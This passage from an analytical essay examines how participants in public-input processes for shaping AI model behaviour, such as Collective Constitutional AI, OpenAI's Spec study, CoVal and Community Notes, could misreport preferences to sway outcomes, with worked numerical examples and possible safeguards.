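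A limit on the number of clauses can give participants a reason to misreport their views. Suppose one place is left and clauses x and y have equal approval. A participant who likes both but prefers x can get x included by disapproving of y. Collective Constitutional AI had such a limit, because the organisers stopped at 95 ideas.

Participants may also have a reason to vote dishonestly if their view of one clause depends on another. Someone may want a model to discuss any political topic, but only if it also has to present all sides. If they expect the second clause to be rejected, they may vote against the first. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them, so participants could not express such a condition.

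The scoring also gave participants a reason to hide their doubts. Group-aware consensus counts only the share who agree, so a "pass" lowers a statement's score as much as a "disagree". A participant who leans towards a statement but is unsure helps it more by voting "agree" than by voting "pass".

The number of people who vote on each clause matters more than the number who take part. If all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139 on average. About 35 per cent of participants belonged to the smaller group, so perhaps 49 of those votes would have come from it. One vote would then have moved that group's agreement by two percentage points. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cutoff, so a single vote could plausibly decide some clauses.

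### Ratings and rankings

CoVal averages ratings, which rewards exaggeration. Its groups were small, with about 17 participants per prompt on average, so one participant who rated a criterion 10 instead of 5 could raise the criterion's average rating by about 0.3.

Criteria that participants wrote themselves are much easier to manipulate, because nobody else saw or rated them. If a participant rates their own new criterion 10, its average is 10. The fuller version of CoVal reduces this advantage by multiplying each average by the fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion, but one author's 10 still counts as much as an average of 5 from 16 people, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. The shorter version keeps the criteria with the highest averages after a model merges similar ones, and people review the result. Hitzig and colleagues do not describe a minimum number of ratings.

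In a test of the criteria, 297 people who had not written them ranked new responses. They preferred the response with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons, about the same rate as returning participants. The criteria therefore capture preferences that others share. However, the test cannot rule out exaggeration, because a participant who reports 10 instead of 5 still reports the direction of their preference honestly.

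Rankings give participants a different reason to misreport their preferences. OpenAI tested some proposed changes by checking whether they brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. Suppose the test compares two rankings of four responses by counting how many of the six pairs they put in the same order, and that a participant cares only about which response comes first.

| | Order of the four responses | Pairs shared with the current rule | Pairs shared with the new rule |
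|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | a b c d | | |
| Proposed new rule | b d a c | | |
| Honest report | b a c d | 5 | 4 |
| Misreport | b d a c | 3 | 6 |

The participant wants b to come first, so they favour the new rule, but their honest ranking counts against it. They can support it fully by submitting the rule's ranking instead of their own. That would require knowing what change OpenAI was considering, and the participants saw only prompts and responses, not proposed rules.

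### Proposing the alternatives

A participant who can add alternatives may be able to change the result without lying about any preference. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda rule is sensitive to near-copies. Suppose three of five raters prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, so a wins. Someone then proposes b′, a slightly worse version of b. The first three raters now rank the alternatives a b b′, and the other two b b′ a. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, b gets 7 points and a gets 6, so b wins although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. OpenAI supplied all four responses itself, so participants could not use this tactic.

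In Collective Constitutional AI, a campaigner could have submitted many versions of one idea to give it more weight in training. The organisers merged duplicates partly to prevent such extra weight, whether deliberate or not. They also required each participant to vote on 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it would hardly stop a determined campaigner.

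### Pretending to belong to the other group

A rule that requires agreement across groups is meant to protect minorities, but it also gives each vote in a small group more weight than a vote in a large one. People can therefore gain influence by passing as members of the small group.

Suppose 100 participants fall into two opinion groups, A with 80 members and B with 20. A clause has the support of 76 members of A and 15 of B. One supporter in A still votes for the clause but votes like a member of B on the other statements, so the software places them in B.

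| | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Score | Result (cutoff 0.723) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 0.7125 | left out |
| One supporter poses as a member of B | 75 of 79 | 16 of 21 | 0.7233 | **included** |

The clause has 91 supporters in both cases, so the misreport would have no effect under a plain count of approvals. When a supporter moves from A to B, support in A barely falls because it is already close to unanimous, while support in B rises from a much lower level.

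Voting falsely on other statements may not hurt the participant's interests either. The statements that separate the groups have little chance of passing anyway, because the groups disagree on them. If 10 per cent of A and 90 per cent of B agree with a statement, its score is 0.09, and one false vote will not make it pass. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the statements that failed for lack of agreement across the groups included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Participants could probably guess which side the other group would take on such statements.

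Opponents can use the same method. Suppose 76 members of A and 16 members of B support a clause, so it scores 0.76 and passes. If two of the clause's four opponents in A pose as members of B, the score falls to 0.71 and the clause fails.

The share of impostors needed stays the same as the group grows, as it does with a clear lead in an ordinary vote. With 80,000 people in A and 20,000 in B, and the same levels of support, it would take 1,000 impostors to get the first clause included.

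A designer could instead group participants by something they cannot easily fake, such as the region where they live. That would stop this misreport, but the groups might not match the divisions of opinion that the rule is supposed to bridge. Huang and colleagues avoided demographic data in their analysis, partly to protect participants' privacy.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, also looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes that correct or explain posts, and others rate how helpful each note is. The original version of its scoring model, which X has published, predicts a rating as

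overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The model learns all these numbers from the ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of their support, and the helpfulness term stays low. In the basic version, the platform shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness term reaches about 0.40.

A simplified case shows how this changes the weight of each rating. Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of −1 rate a note 0.9 on average, and 10 raters with a viewpoint of +1 rate it 0.5 on average. The plain average is 0.86. The model in effect draws a line through the two groups' averages and takes its value at a viewpoint of zero, which is 0.70. That value rises by 0.05 if one of the ten switches from "not helpful" (0) to "helpful" (1), but by less than 0.006 if one of the ninety does.

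A rater on the crowded side would therefore have about nine times as much influence if the model placed them on the other side. They can try to get placed there by rating other notes as someone on that side would. This takes more effort than it would in a single Polis vote, because the model uses a long record of ratings, but the rater can reuse the false position.

X's software has some safeguards. It adds imaginary extreme ratings to test how far a note's score could move, which reveals notes whose outcome a few raters could change. It also ignores raters whose judgments too often differ from the final outcome, which has the same drawback as weighting raters by their agreement with the majority. Truong and colleagues simulated the system in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) and found that a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress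 helpful notes that they targeted. That result depends on the simulation's assumptions and doesn't measure how often real users try this.

### Generative social choice

A single list of rules may not satisfy everyone equally. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that picks several statements so that each represents an equal share of the participants. A language model writes candidate statements and uses each participant's survey answers to predict how strongly that person would agree with them.

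If six participants are to get two statements, each statement should represent three people. The method first finds the statement whose third-highest rating is highest, so at least three people like it at least that much. It assigns the statement to the three who like it most, removes them, and repeats with the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that, if the model writes and predicts perfectly, no group large enough to deserve its own statement will have members who all rate their assigned statements below some level and all rate some other statement above it. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 US participants said that the five chosen statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

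The proof takes the participants' ratings as given and does not show that honest ratings are optimal. A small example shows that they are not always optimal.

| Participant | Statement x | Statement y | Statement z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With honest ratings, the method picks x first and assigns it to participants 1, 2 and 3. It then picks z for participants 4, 5 and 6. Participant 3 prefers y and can get it by rating x as 0. The third-best rating of x then falls to 1, so the method picks y first, for participants 3, 4 and 5, and then x for participants 1, 2 and 6. Participant 3 now has their favourite, and x is still on the list. Participant 6 is worse off, because they get x, which they rate 1, instead of z, which they rate 3.

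This is *free-riding*, in which a person hides their support for something that others will secure anyway. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem. Dominik Peters proved in 2018 that no non-random rule for picking three or more candidates from approval votes can satisfy even weak forms of both proportional representation and strategy-proofness if it also meets a mild efficiency condition. His theorem does not directly cover statements written by a language model, where a participant must also guess how the model will interpret their answers. That makes a misreport harder to plan, but nobody has shown that it makes honesty optimal.

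### Choosing participants at random

Random selection limits how much a campaign can gain by mobilising its supporters. Suppose 1 per cent of the population belongs to a campaign. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of its members, and the chance of more than 25 is below one in 10,000. In an open vote with 1,000 ordinary participants, the campaign can add 300 volunteers and make up nearly a quarter of the total. Random selection from a reliable list of real people also makes extra accounts useless.

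Ten impostors may still be enough to change the result. With 800 people in group A, 200 in group B and the same levels of support as before, they would get the first clause included. They would not have to meet, because a campaign could tell all its supporters in advance how to vote if invited. Each member of a sample of 1,000 also has far more influence than each voter in a vote of a million. Random selection thus protects against organised groups but gives each individual a larger incentive to vote strategically.

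None of the three projects tested these mathematical arguments or drew participants purely at random. For Collective Constitutional AI, a survey company recruited a sample that matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography. OpenAI's participants had to read English. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that people chose whether to join, so a campaign might have got its members included by having them sign up.

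Coyne uses philosophers' arguments for choosing political representatives by lot to support the link between random selection and raters' authority. That authority may give raters a reason to take the task seriously, but that doesn't mean they will report honestly.

### What participants know

A participant who wants to pose as a member of another group must know what that group thinks, and one who wants to withhold support from a safe statement must know that it will be adopted anyway. Keeping running totals secret until voting ends makes both harder. The evidence comes from elections and laboratory votes, where people act on polls and past results, not from tests on public input to AI.

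Collective Constitutional AI used secrecy well in choosing participants. The organisers wanted only people with some knowledge of generative AI, but Anthropic reports that people were screened by being asked which topics they had recently discussed or read about, with the economy, TikTok and music among the options. Since people couldn't tell which answer would qualify them, they had little reason to lie.

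Secrecy is harder to keep if a developer repeats the exercise. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their data, which lets outsiders check the work, but Anthropic's data also shows which statements divided the two groups. A campaigner could use it to imitate the other group in the next round. Using new dividing statements each time would make the old data less useful to campaigners.

Hiding participants' proposals from one another stops people from copying popular ones, but in CoVal it also left each participant as the only judge of their own criterion. Showing each new criterion to a few other participants, chosen at random, would give it independent ratings without revealing the totals.

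### The drafter's discretion

The people who edit the answers can change the result more than any participant can. The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which of the 1,127 statements to remove, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. Three people then merged similar statements. They made a single principle from three statements that participants had voted on separately: one against saying racist or sexist things, one against encouraging racism, and one against discrimination by race or sexual preference. OpenAI's reviewers also considered dangers that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation.

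Editors' discretion can make misreporting less attractive, because an editor may notice a suspicious proposal or refuse to act on it. But it also gives participants a reason to try to influence the editors instead. A participant in OpenAI's study who wanted to change the Spec might have done better to write a persuasive justification than to distort a ranking, since the staff read the justifications and a model used them to judge proposed changes. Anyone with access to the editors could skip the public process. The projects' own accounts describe how much the editors decided, but they include no test of whether this made participants more or less honest.

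Much of the discretion also remains after the text is final. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody still has to resolve conflicts between a constitution's principles. A participant who gets a clause adopted may therefore gain less than they expected, which weakens their motive to misreport but also their reason to take part.

OpenAI says it did not check its final proposals with the participants. A closing vote between the existing text and the new draft would let participants reject a draft that misrepresents them. Voting honestly would again be optimal for anyone who cares only about that choice. But participants would have to accept or reject the whole draft, and someone who expects a better one next year might vote against a draft they prefer to the existing text.
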